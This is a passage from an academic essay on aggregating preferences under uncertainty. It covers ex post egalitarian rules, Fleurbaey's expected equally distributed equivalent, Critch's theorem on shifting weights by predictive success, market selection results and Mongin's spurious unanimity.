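Subtracting half the gap is the same as multiplying the lower utility by 1.5 and the higher by 0.5. The worse-off component therefore gets three times the weight of the better-off, and the larger weight can go to different components in different states. Apart from a factor of two, this is the two-person version of a rule based on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality.

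The agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory because it averages the scores of outcomes using one set of probabilities. It also doesn't want to repeat a coin toss, since Q scores 0.5 both before and after the coin lands. Because the agent satisfies these axioms but its rule is not a fixed weighted sum, Harsanyi's theorem implies that it violates ex ante Pareto.

Suppose the agent can give A and B 9 each for certain, or toss a coin between (20, 0) and (0, 20). The certain option scores 18, and the coin toss scores $20 - 10 = 10$ however it lands. The agent therefore takes the certain option, although each component's expected amount is 10 from the toss and only 9 from the certain option. The agent would refuse any such toss unless the winner received more than 36, so it would turn down even tosses that almost doubled each component's expected amount.

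Adler and Sanchirico accept this kind of drawback. They write that policymakers should focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects" (quoted in Mongin and Pivato).

### Fleurbaey's criterion

Some ex post egalitarian rules are harder to defend than others. One familiar rule adds the square roots of the utilities in each state and takes the expected value of that sum. Suppose A and B can either have 9 each for certain or share a gamble that gives both 20 or both 0, with equal chances. The rule favours the certain option, which scores 6, over the gamble, which scores about 4.47. But A and B both prefer the gamble, which can't produce any inequality between them. Their utilities already reflect their own attitudes to risk, so the rule makes the agent more cautious than either of them. Fleurbaey objects that concern about inequality cannot justify this paternalism when there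 is no inequality.

Ord (2015) goes further in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, arguing that prioritarianism can recommend acts that increase inequality, lower total well-being and make everyone worse off in expectation. The square-root rule does this if we replace the certain option with a coin toss that decides which component gets 9 and which gets 8. The coin toss is more unequal than the shared gamble, and it lowers the expected total from 20 to 17 and each component's expected utility from 10 to 8.5. The rule still ranks it higher, by 5.83 to 4.47.

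Fleurbaey avoids these cases with a criterion he calls the *expected equally distributed equivalent*. For each outcome, the agent finds the level of utility that would make the outcome exactly as good if every component had it. It then averages these levels over the states. If the agent measures inequality with square roots, the equivalent level for $n$ components is

$$e(u_1,\ldots,u_n) = \left(\frac{\sqrt{u_1}+\cdots+\sqrt{u_n}}{n}\right)^2.$$

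An outcome of (20, 0) is then as good as (5, 5). The table compares this criterion with the two square-root rules. In the opposed gamble, one component gets 20 and the other gets 0.

| Prospect | Sum of square roots of expected utilities | Expected sum of square roots | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 each for certain | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Opposed gamble | 6.32 | 4.47 | 5 |
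| Shared gamble | 6.32 | 4.47 | 10 |

The two gambles differ only in the last column. An agent that uses Fleurbaey's criterion accepts the shared gamble, which both components favor, and refuses the opposed one.

Fleurbaey derives the criterion from three conditions: statewise dominance, respect for everyone's expected utility when everyone faces the same risk without inequality, and respect for unanimous preferences when there is no risk. The proof replaces the outcome in each state with its equally distributed equivalent, which by dominance leaves the prospect's value unchanged. All the components now face the same risk, so they agree on how to rank prospects, and the agent must follow their common expected utility.

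Half the "total minus half the gap" score is also an equally distributed equivalent. Fleurbaey favours rank-based rules like this one because they satisfy ex ante Pareto in more cases. If A is at least as well off as B in every state, each person's weight stays the same across states, so the rule reduces to a weighted sum of expected utilities. The square-root version is guaranteed to satisfy ex ante Pareto only when there is no inequality in any state.

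Fleurbaey's criterion has unusual implications for public safety. Suppose a hazard would give each of two people a 50 per cent chance of dying. It might be certain to kill exactly one of them, it might threaten them independently, or it might kill either both or neither. Someone who looks only at each person's own risk will think preventing the hazard is equally important in all three cases. On the criterion, prevention is most important when exactly one death is certain and least important when the two would live or die together. Many people would instead give priority to avoiding a catastrophe that kills both. Fleurbaey thinks they may be worrying about the survival of later generations, whom a full evaluation would include anyway.

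The most serious difficulty he finds concerns risks that only some people take:

| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann's gamble | 4.1, 2 | 0.1, 2 | 2.1, 2 |
| Shared gamble | 2.9, 2.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.9, 1.9 |

Ann's gamble seems better than the safe option, since it affects only Ann and she expects to gain. The safe option seems better than the shared gamble, from which both people expect less. Ann's gamble should then be better than the shared gamble. But the shared gamble gives a more equal outcome in both states, with 0.3 units less total utility. Someone willing to give up that much utility for equality will think the shared gamble's outcome is better whichever way the coin lands, and so can't rank the shared gamble below Ann's without violating dominance.

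The expected utility given up for equality can be made as small as one likes by bringing the expected utilities closer to 2, so the argument applies to anyone with any aversion to inequality. Fleurbaey proves that an evaluator who accepts both dominance and this limited form of the Pareto principle must use a weighted sum. This result is stronger than Harsanyi's because it needs neither the full expected-utility axioms nor the full ex ante Pareto principle.

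The problem also arises for real decisions, because past generations no longer face any risk. Fleurbaey's criterion implies that how well off they were can affect which risks people should take now. He replies that it is reasonable to worry about ending up worse off than one's ancestors, and compares this concern to sustainability. That makes the result less strange in the case of generations, but it doesn't explain why Bob's fixed utility should count against a gamble that Ann wants to take and that cannot affect him.

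A later puzzle concerns how to compare people's outcomes. Suppose Ann and Bob both prefer more money to less, but Ann prefers an even chance of £100 or nothing to £40 for certain, and Bob prefers the £40. Suppose also that when no risk is involved, they are equally well off if they have the same amount of money. They are then equally well off if both take £40. By dominance, they are also equally well off if both take the gamble, since they would have the same amount in every state. But if we respect their preferences, Ann is better off with the gamble than with the £40, and Bob is worse off with it, so they can't be equally well off in both cases. An evaluator must let people's attitudes to risk affect comparisons even where no risk is involved, override some of their preferences, or give up dominance. Fleurbaey's criterion does the first if its utilities come from preferences between gambles.

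### The argument from full information

Rejecting ex ante Pareto means sometimes refusing an option that every component prefers. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that this can be justified because the components' agreement may depend on their ignorance.

In their main example, two ten-year-old children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger named Teresa treats them. She has two medicines and must give both children the same one. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight (utility 0.8). The second would give one child full sight (utility 1) and leave the other with severely impaired sight (utility 0.65). Each child is equally likely to get full sight, so the second medicine gives each an expected utility of 0.825. Ex ante Pareto therefore favours it.

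Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa gives some priority to the worse off. If she knew which child would be lucky, she would choose the medicine that gives both children 0.8 over the one that gives the lucky child 1 and the other 0.65, although this lowers the total from 1.65 to 1.6. She doesn't know whether Adam or Bill would be lucky, but she knows that either way she would choose the equal medicine for the sake of the other child. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. Their principle is that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, you should rank them that way before you learn the state.

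They use guardians to explain why the children's agreement does little to justify the choice. Suppose Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one, while Bill's guardian thought that Bill had an even chance. She couldn't justify the second medicine to Bill by saying that his guardian had approved it in ignorance. A guardian who knew the facts would represent Bill's interests better. In the original case Teresa can't consult an informed guardian for each child, but she knows that one of the two would object.

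The argument supports refusing the opposed gamble in the earlier table, but gives no reason to refuse the shared one. If Adam were the only patient, someone with full information would prefer the gamble in one state and the certain treatment in the other, so the principle would not settle the choice. The same is true when two children share all their risks.

A defender of ex ante Pareto can reply that Teresa's situation differs from that of someone who knows more than the guardians do. Nobody knows which child will be lucky, and as far as anyone can tell, the second medicine is better for both Adam and Bill. If she rejected it, she would be giving each child a worse prospect because of an objection that neither has yet. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it is enough to know that one child will have the objection. The disagreement is about whether an objection counts before anyone knows whose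 it is, and stating the principle of full information more carefully won't settle that.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* suggests that the ex ante Pareto principle is incomplete, because what a person can expect depends on how one identifies that person. Adam and Bill each expect 0.825 from the second medicine, but "the child who will end up worse off" expects 0.65. On what the article calls the supervaluationist reading, the principle applies only if an option is better for everyone under every suitable way of identifying them. The second medicine fails this test, so an egalitarian can accept the principle without having to choose that medicine. The article prefers this reading to a weaker requirement, which would make the principle equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. Someone who doubts that "the child who will end up worse off" has any interests beyond Adam's and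 Bill's may still prefer to identify the children by name.

Diamond's supporters can object that utilities leave out part of the outcome. A child who ends up with 0.65 after an equal chance of full sight may have less to complain about than one who never had a chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take no position on this. They say Teresa can ignore equal chances if they are valuable only because they prevent favouritism and everyone already knows she is impartial. If an equal chance is itself a fair share of something valuable, she should include it in the description of each outcome. She would then have to compare 0.8 for both children with an unequal outcome in which the worse-off child had an equal chance.

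If the past chance makes up for enough of the inequality, the second medicine is better in both states, and the principle of full information supports it. This makes the principle compatible with Diamond's view, but it weakens the case against ex ante Pareto, since Teresa may now choose the option that both children prefer. The principle also risks becoming empty, because almost any preference between prospects will satisfy dominance if the description of an outcome can include anything about the prospect that led to it. In his own work, Fleurbaey left an explicit account of fair lotteries to future research. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) take up this problem in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*.

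Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for the patients' autonomy requires Teresa to give them the second medicine, even if they are adults who ask for it. This is partly because their request rests on incomplete information and partly because the medicine belongs to her. Respecting people's autonomy means deferring to them about choices they have a right to make, and Teresa has the right to decide how her medicine is used.

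Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also concede that a doctor acting purely for a patient should not recommend something that is bad for her in expectation. But they think that the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force had a further responsibility to distribute health fairly. In 2009, it recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms for each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. Routine screening would still have prevented some early deaths, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that the task force should not have treated the small expected benefit to each woman of forgoing it as decisive. Whether their argument applies therefore depends on whether the decision-maker may pursue fairness as well as the expected interests of those affected.

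### Valuing both kinds of fairness

Fleurbaey's criterion still ranks P and Q equally if their utilities describe everything that matters, so it doesn't answer Diamond. Someone could reasonably think that Q is fairer than P, and that R is fairer than Q. The economists Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a family of rules that can give this ranking. The agent considers several sets of weights, one weight for each component in each state, and scores a prospect by the lowest weighted sum that it gets from any of them. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the method with four sets:

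| Set | A, state 1 | A, state 2 | B, state 1 | B, state 2 | Score of P | Score of Q | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lowest | | | | | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

P does badly because two of the sets give A little weight in both states. Q always satisfies one component, but in sets 1 and 3 the satisfied component has fairly low weights. R gets the same score from every set. Mongin and Pivato point out that it isn't clear how an agent should choose the sets, or what the weights mean.

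Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin propose a weighted average of an ex ante egalitarian score and an ex post one. Fleurbaey objects that this average has the drawbacks of both, since it can violate dominance as well as ex ante Pareto.

These compromises also fail to avoid the problem of repeated tosses. With the four sets of weights above, Q scores 0.4 before the coin lands. Afterwards the agent is in the position of P or its mirror image, each of which scores 0.3, and a new toss would bring the score back to 0.4. The same happens under any rule that treats A and B alike and ranks Q above P, unless the agent takes into account the chances its components have already had.

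## The case for letting weights follow predictive success

Egalitarians reject the fixed weighted sum even when every component accepts the same probabilities. If the components disagree about the probabilities, premises like Harsanyi's also contradict one another. One response is to keep ex ante Pareto, let each component judge a prospect by its own beliefs, and give up the fixed weights.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found that the agent must give more weight over time to whichever components predicted its observations better. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restated the result, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, added a small simulation. All three papers are about people, companies or states that build a machine together. But the mathematics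 requires only that each party have a utility function and a set of beliefs, so it also applies to the components of a single agent.

### The cake bet

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will be red and a 10 per cent chance that it will be green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour, each knows what the other believes, and the robot will see the cake before it acts.

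If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob get 20 each. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, so both prefer this policy to sharing.

The policy is a bet on the colour, and Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may not affect anything else Alice and Bob do, but whoever holds the stakes needs to know it.

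A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum, with weight $r$ on Alice's utility and $1-r$ on Bob's. Giving Alice the cake scores $30r$, sharing scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. The colour appears in none of these scores, so the robot does the same thing either way:

- If $r$ is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake.
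- If $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, they share it.
- If $r$ is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake.

When $r$ is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between sharing the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could use the colour to break the tie. But Alice would still never get more than half, and the same is true of Bob when $r$ is 2/3. Whatever the value of $r$, at least one of them expects no more than 20.

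Fixed weights do produce the bet if the robot applies them earlier, to the expected utilities of whole policies. The table lists the Pareto-optimal policies that don't randomise, with the initial weights that favour each one.

| If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | Above 0.95 |
| All to Alice | Share | 29 | 18 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
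| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Share | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | Below 0.05 |

The table omits the option of sharing the cake whatever its colour because both Alice and Bob expect more from the bet. A robot that starts with equal weights therefore chooses the bet. To carry it out, the robot has to act as if Alice mattered more than Bob after it sees a red cake.

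Critch and Russell also have a practical reason for wanting such policies. Two countries that can't agree on how a shared AI system should behave may race to build separate ones, leaving less time to make them safe. A joint system is more attractive if each country expects, by its own estimate, to do well out of it. Critics object that Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because their beliefs contradict each other, and that the bet yields a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, compared with 40 from sharing.

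### The theorem

The general result covers an agent that acts over a fixed number of steps, making an observation and then choosing an action at each step. Each component has its own probabilities for what the agent will observe and how the world will respond to the agent's actions. Each also has a utility function over the whole course of events, which doesn't have to be a sum of rewards from separate steps. The components can disagree about what hidden states the world might be in, but must agree only on the number of steps and on which actions and observations are possible.

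Let $h$ be the agent's history so far, made up of observations $o_1,\ldots,o_t$ and actions $a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1}$. Let $P_i(o_1,\ldots,o_t \mid a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1})$ be the probability that component $i$ initially gave to those observations, supposing that the agent took those actions. If the component's initial weight is $w_i$, its weight after $h$ is

$$w_i(h) = \frac{w_i\,P_i(o_1,\ldots,o_t \mid a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1})}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o_1,\ldots,o_t \mid a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1})}.$$

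The agent then chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i(h)\,E_i[u_i \mid h, a].$$

The agent uses each component's own beliefs, updated on everything observed so far, to estimate how good each action would be for that component. It multiplies each estimate by the component's current weight, which is the initial weight times the probability the component gave to the observations, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The estimates assume that the agent will follow the same rule at later steps, so one works out the policy backwards from the last step.

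Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it follows this rule for some set of nonnegative initial weights. He calls a policy Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for every component. Under the stricter definition, on which no component can gain unless another loses, a policy that follows the rule can fail to be Pareto optimal if an initial weight is zero. For example, a robot that gave Bob no weight might throw away something that only Bob wanted. If all the initial weights are positive, the policy is always Pareto optimal in the stricter sense too.

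If the components share beliefs, they all assign the same probability to any given observation. The probabilities then cancel, so the weights never change. Critch and Russell obtain Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum as this special case.

A component gains weight only by predicting observations. The formula conditions on the agent's own actions, so a component gains no weight by predicting them.

### The proof

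The geometric argument for weighted sums still works if each component's expected utility comes from its own probabilities. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises

$$w_A\,E_A[u_A] + w_B\,E_B[u_B]$$

for some initial weights. This sum ranks whole policies, but it doesn't yet tell the agent what to do after a particular history.

To find out, Critch combines the two components' decision problems into one. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin before the agent starts and hides the result, $B$. With probability $w_A$ the result is "Alice", in which case the world behaves as Alice believes it does and the agent's payoff is Alice's utility. With probability $w_B$ the result is "Bob", and Bob's beliefs and utility apply instead. The agent's expected payoff from any policy is the weighted sum above. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob exactly when it is the best policy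 for one ordinary agent that doesn't know how the coin landed.

Two standard facts about ordinary agents complete the proof. First, by Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, a plan that is best at the start is still best after any history that the agent thought possible. Second, the agent learns about $B$ from its observations by Bayes' rule, so the probability that $B$ is "Alice" becomes proportional to $w_A$ times the probability that Alice gave to those observations. The agent's expected payoff from an action is then the sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, weighted by the probabilities that $B$ is "Alice" and "Bob", which are the shifted weights.

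In the cake case with equal weights, the hidden coin is fair. A red cake is nine times as likely if the coin landed on "Alice", so after seeing red, the robot gives "Alice" a probability of 0.9. Giving Alice the cake is then worth $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, sharing is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth $0.1 \times 30 = 3$.

The agent is therefore still an expected-utility maximiser, with one set of probabilities and one utility function, but both involve $B$, which Critch describes as "merely a fiction". Described without $B$, the robot acts as if red and green were equally likely, counting Alice's utility nine times as much as Bob's if the cake is red and one-ninth as much if it is green. No fixed sum of their utilities under a single belief can produce this behaviour, because the probability of red would multiply the scores of all three actions after a red cake equally, so changing it would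 never change which action scores highest.

Critch also considers treating $B$ as an actual hidden fact about both how the world works and which utility function is correct. He finds this somewhat unnatural because it mixes claims about what is with claims about what ought to be. But he suggests that if a person's choices happened to fit the theorem, that person might experience a shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

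### How quickly the weights move

Each observation multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Suppose that the robot sees several cakes before it decides, and that Alice and Bob each treat the colours as independent. The table gives Alice's weight under strong and mild disagreement when she and Bob start with equal weights.

| Colours seen | Alice 90% red, Bob 10% | Alice 60% red, Bob 40% |
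|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Red, red | 0.988 | 0.692 |
| Red, red, red | 0.9986 | 0.771 |
| Red, green | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A weight shift doesn't always change what the agent does. The robot gives Alice the whole cake only when her weight is above 2/3. Under mild disagreement, one red cake brings her weight to 0.6, so the robot still divides the next cake equally. A second red cake brings it to about 0.69, and the robot then gives her the whole cake.

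Alice and Bob would want this delay. If they bet on a single colour, each would expect $0.6 \times 30 = 18$, which is less than the 20 from sharing. If the robot waits for two cakes and departs from equal shares only when the colours match, each expects $0.36 \times 30 + 0.48 \times 20 = 20.4$.

The threshold is 2/3 because half a cake is worth two-thirds as much as a whole one. If half were worth only 15, the robot would give everything to whoever had the larger weight, however small the difference. If the robot could cut the cake anywhere and each person's utility were the logarithm of their share, the best division would match the weights exactly. Under mild disagreement, Alice would then get 60 per cent of the cake after one red observation. So how sharply behaviour responds to a shift in weights depends on how quickly each component's gains diminish.

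Under strong disagreement, Alice expects her weight to rise from 0.5 to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ after one cake, and Bob expects the same for his. They can't both be right, since the weights must sum to 1. Red and green are equally likely under the robot's combined probabilities, so Alice's expected weight stays at 0.5. More generally, no component expects its weight to fall when it uses its own beliefs, so all of them can welcome the arrangement in advance.

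### Which components lose in the long run

Over many observations, the weights depend on how far each component's beliefs are from the truth. The usual measure of this distance is *relative entropy*. If outcome $s$ really occurs with probability $\rho_s$ and component $i$ gives it probability $p_i(s)$, the relative entropy is

$$D_i = \sum_s \rho_s \log \frac{\rho_s}{p_i(s)}.$$

A component's relative entropy, $D$, is zero if its probabilities are correct and positive otherwise. When the observations are independent, the logarithm of the ratio of A's weight to B's changes by an average of $D_B - D_A$ per observation, so the component with the larger relative entropy loses weight exponentially.

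For example, suppose that 70 per cent of cakes are red, Alice expects 90 per cent and Bob expects 60 per cent. Alice's relative entropy is about 0.154 and Bob's is about 0.022. If they start with equal weights and 35 of the first 50 cakes are red, Alice's weight falls to about 0.0014. She was right that most cakes are red but too confident, and each green cake divides the ratio of her weight to Bob's by four.

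Economists have studied the same process in markets, where traders with different beliefs gain and lose wealth. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, show that if every trader is wrong, the least inaccurate one still ends up with nearly all the wealth, and prices come to reflect that trader's mistaken beliefs.

If two components are equally inaccurate, their weights don't settle down. Suppose half of the cakes are red, but Alice still expects 90 per cent to be red and Bob 10 per cent. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of her weight to Bob's by nine, and each green cake divides it by nine. After 100 cakes, the numbers of red and green cakes will typically differ by around ten, so one weight will be about 3.5 billion times the other. Blume and Easley show that two such traders in a market each come arbitrarily close to owning everything, again and again. An agent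 that followed the theorem would alternate between long periods of serving almost only Alice and almost only Bob, although they predict equally well.

This also wastes information. The average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs is exactly right, but the robot's combined forecast follows whoever has been lucky recently. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes a similar point about market models in which only the most accurate agent survives. Such a market loses the accuracy it could have gained by balancing opposite biases.

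Components that learn from experience do better than those with fixed mistakes, but they can still lose weight if they consider more possibilities than they need to. Blume and Easley study traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose range of hypotheses includes the truth. Traders who have to estimate more parameters learn more slowly, and this is enough to drive them out of the market. Each extra parameter reduces a trader's relative wealth by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations. If a component had one unnecessary parameter, its relative weight would have fallen by a factor of about 100 after 10,000 observations, apart from a constant, even though its predictions had become almost perfect.

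### Syndicates and markets

The link between beliefs and shares is much older than Critch's theorem. The economist Robert Wilson used the term *syndicate* for a group that takes risks jointly and divides the proceeds. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) found a Pareto-optimal way for such a group to pay dividends over time in a simple special case. The group acts like one individual whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members.

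Suppose, for example, that every member has logarithmic utility. In each state, the best division gives each member a share proportional to the member's weight times the probability that the member gave to that state. Once the members agree to this division, the group ranks total payoffs like someone with logarithmic utility whose beliefs are the weighted average of theirs. This pools the members' beliefs only for ranking totals. It doesn't provide a joint probability for judging every possible way of dividing the proceeds, so it is consistent with the earlier result that no such probability exists.

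Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, later corrected Wilson's main result on groups with differing beliefs. They showed that linear contracts, in which each member's share changes at a constant rate with the total, are sufficient for a syndicate to exist, but are necessary only for groups that form syndicates under an arbitrary set of beliefs.

Economists also ask whether trading moves wealth towards people with accurate beliefs. In Blume and Easley's main example, traders have logarithmic utility, are equally patient, and can buy claims that pay out only in a particular state. Suppose Alice and Bob each own half the wealth, and consider a claim that pays out if the next cake is red. Alice puts 90 per cent of her investment into these claims and Bob puts in 10 per cent of his. If the cake is red, Alice ends up with 90 per cent of the wealth,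 equal to her weight in the theorem. Blume and Easley sum up their example by saying that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

The general connection comes from the condition for a Pareto-optimal division of goods. At time $t$, after history $h$, the quantity

$$w_i\,\beta_i^{\,t}\,P_i(h)\,u_i'(c_i)$$

must be the same for every trader who consumes something. Here $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor, which is higher for more patient people, and $u_i'(c_i)$ is the value to the trader of one more unit of consumption. If history turns out to be much less likely by Bob's beliefs than by Alice's, an extra unit must be worth much more to Bob than to Alice to keep the two sides equal. Since additional units are worth more to people who have less, Bob must consume less.

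Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, shows that markets eventually drive out inaccurate predictors if everyone has the same discount factor and chooses how much to save. He contrasts this with Blume and Easley (1992), where everyone follows the same savings rule. There, people who maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome end up with all the wealth, but if nobody does so, the most accurate predictors need not prosper.

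Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to every Pareto-optimal allocation in their setting. They found that survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Patience can therefore make up for bad predictions. Suppose a coin is fair. Alice knows this and has a discount factor of 0.90, while Bob thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance and has a discount factor of 0.95. Bob eventually has almost everything, because his greater patience outweighs his error.

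These results need conditions that real markets may not meet. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that the market selects accurate traders if endowments or relative risk aversion are bounded, but that the result doesn't extend much beyond those cases. Blume and Easley give an example in which traders can't buy a separate claim for each state. One trader correctly believes that an asset will double in value, while another thinks that it will triple. The optimist therefore saves more, and by the tenth period the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth has fallen from a half to about 2.5 per cent. They admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that disagreement and competition alone don't reward accuracy. The accurate trader also needed a way to bet against the optimist. In Critch's theorem, the agent's policy settles every bet that its available actions allow and that all the components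 would accept.

Such bets can also arise when people share the same beliefs. If beliefs are shared and the total to be divided is certain, expected-utility maximisers who dislike risk insure one another fully and never bet. *Betting Under Common Beliefs* (Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) adds a trader who gives some probabilities more or less weight than expected utility theory allows, and shows that betting can then be Pareto optimal. The weights in Critch's theorem stay fixed under shared beliefs partly because every component maximises expected utility.

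The comparison with markets is also imperfect because traders consume separately, whereas the components of an agent often share a single outcome. That outcome may still score well by the values of a component with almost no weight if the favoured component has similar values.

### A small simulation

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple program in which an agent moves across a grid to a goal. They gave the agent two components, each with its own model of the world. The first rewarded reaching goal 1, and in its model every move succeeded. The second rewarded reaching goal 2, and in its model the ice was slippery, so each move had a 20 per cent chance of carrying the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. They used a standard approximate method to find a policy for the combined problem, then ran that policy in the world each model described.

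In the world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successful moves in a row, it turned and went to goal 1. The second component's beliefs gave that run a probability of $0.8^8$, or about 0.17, so the run multiplied the first component's relative weight by about six.

In the slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The first component had given this zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Later successes could not have restored that weight, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If the component had given slipping a 1 per cent probability, the slip would only have divided its relative weight by 20. A component that gives zero probability to something the agent might observe risks losing all its influence permanently.

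Desai and colleagues also examined how the losing component would view the agent's behaviour along the way. At each point on the two routes, they ran 100 simulations in the world that the losing component believed in and averaged that component's rewards. In the first world, the second component expected a good chance of success until the agent turned away from goal 2, when its expectations dropped sharply. In the slippery world, the first component could tell after one move that the agent would never go to goal 1. A party in that position may be tempted to end the cooperation, so the value of the original agreement depends partly on whether it can still bind the loser.

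The simulation shows that an agent can compute and follow such a policy, and that the weights can shift gradually or suddenly. It is small, with two hand-written sets of beliefs and one route in each world. It provides no evidence about whether people should accept the arrangement, or whether it should apply to the values of one person.

### What the theorem leaves open

Critch doesn't think Pareto optimality is enough to make an agreement fair. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, but Bob would have no reason to accept it if he could do better alone. The parties choose the initial weights by bargaining, and the theorem describes how those weights should change afterwards. When policies tie for the highest weighted sum, Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly to break the tie.

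The parties may also have reason to lie. Alice could exaggerate how well she would do without an agreement to get Bob to offer her a larger initial weight. She could also misreport her beliefs to make the robot's decisions seem to matter more to her than they do. Critch leaves it to future work to design a method that rewards honesty.

Critch's most important assumption is that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have already had the chance to learn from them. If Alice discovered that Bob had spoken to the baker, she should move towards his view of the colour instead of betting against it. If she knew only that he had information she lacked, she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for it, but Critch doesn't say how much. The components of a single agent usually have access to the same observations, so a lasting disagreement between them must come from different starting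 beliefs or different ways of interpreting the evidence.

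## The case against unanimity that rests on conflicting beliefs

Alice and Bob both prefer betting on the colour of the cake to cutting it in half, because each is confident that the other will lose. Compared with sharing, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 20, so the bet lowers their total utility from 40 to 30 whether the cake is red or green. Ex ante Pareto still ranks the bet above sharing because they both prefer it, and the argument for shifting weights depends on ex ante Pareto.

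### Agreement for opposite reasons

Agreement on a choice for reasons that contradict one another is known as *spurious unanimity*, a term from the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin. He wrote the main paper on it, *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), in 1997. In it he imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as the people agree to it. One group expects the bridge to bring in foreign goods, people and techniques that will sweep away a way of life it considers backward. The other group values that way of life and thinks the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen, so it expects the bridge only to make poor people's lives a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin claims that this agreement gives the organisation no reason to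 build it.

His argument is about an observer who ranks options on other people's behalf. The observer needs reasons for the ranking, and a bare preference isn't a reason, because it may express only a taste or overlook important consequences. So the observer must look at the reasons behind people's preferences. The observer can't bring in reasons of their own, because the Pareto principle is meant to be individualistic. The observer can adopt people's reasons if everyone shares them, but the Pareto principle provides no way to choose between reasons that conflict.

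The bridge may still be a good idea, but the observer can support it only by taking a side on what it will do and whether that would be welcome. Mongin supposes that everyone in the country has thought carefully and maximises expected utility, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone being irrational.

In his formal version there are two outcomes, $c$ and $d$, and an event $E$. Act $a$ leads to $c$ if $E$ occurs and to $d$ otherwise, and act $b$ does the reverse. For person $i$, the expected utility of $a$ minus that of $b$ is

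$$\big(2P_i(E)-1\big)\,\big(u_i(c)-u_i(d)\big).$$

The first factor is positive if the person thinks $E$ more likely than not, and the second is positive if the person prefers $c$ to $d$. Suppose one person thinks $E$ likely and prefers $c$, while another thinks $E$ unlikely and prefers $d$. Both factors are positive for the first person and negative for the second, so the product is positive for both people. They agree on $a$ although they disagree about both considerations that bear on the choice, whether $E$ is likely and whether $c$ is better than $d$. In the cake case, $E$ is the event that the cake is red, $c$ gives the cake to Alice and $d$ gives it to Bob.

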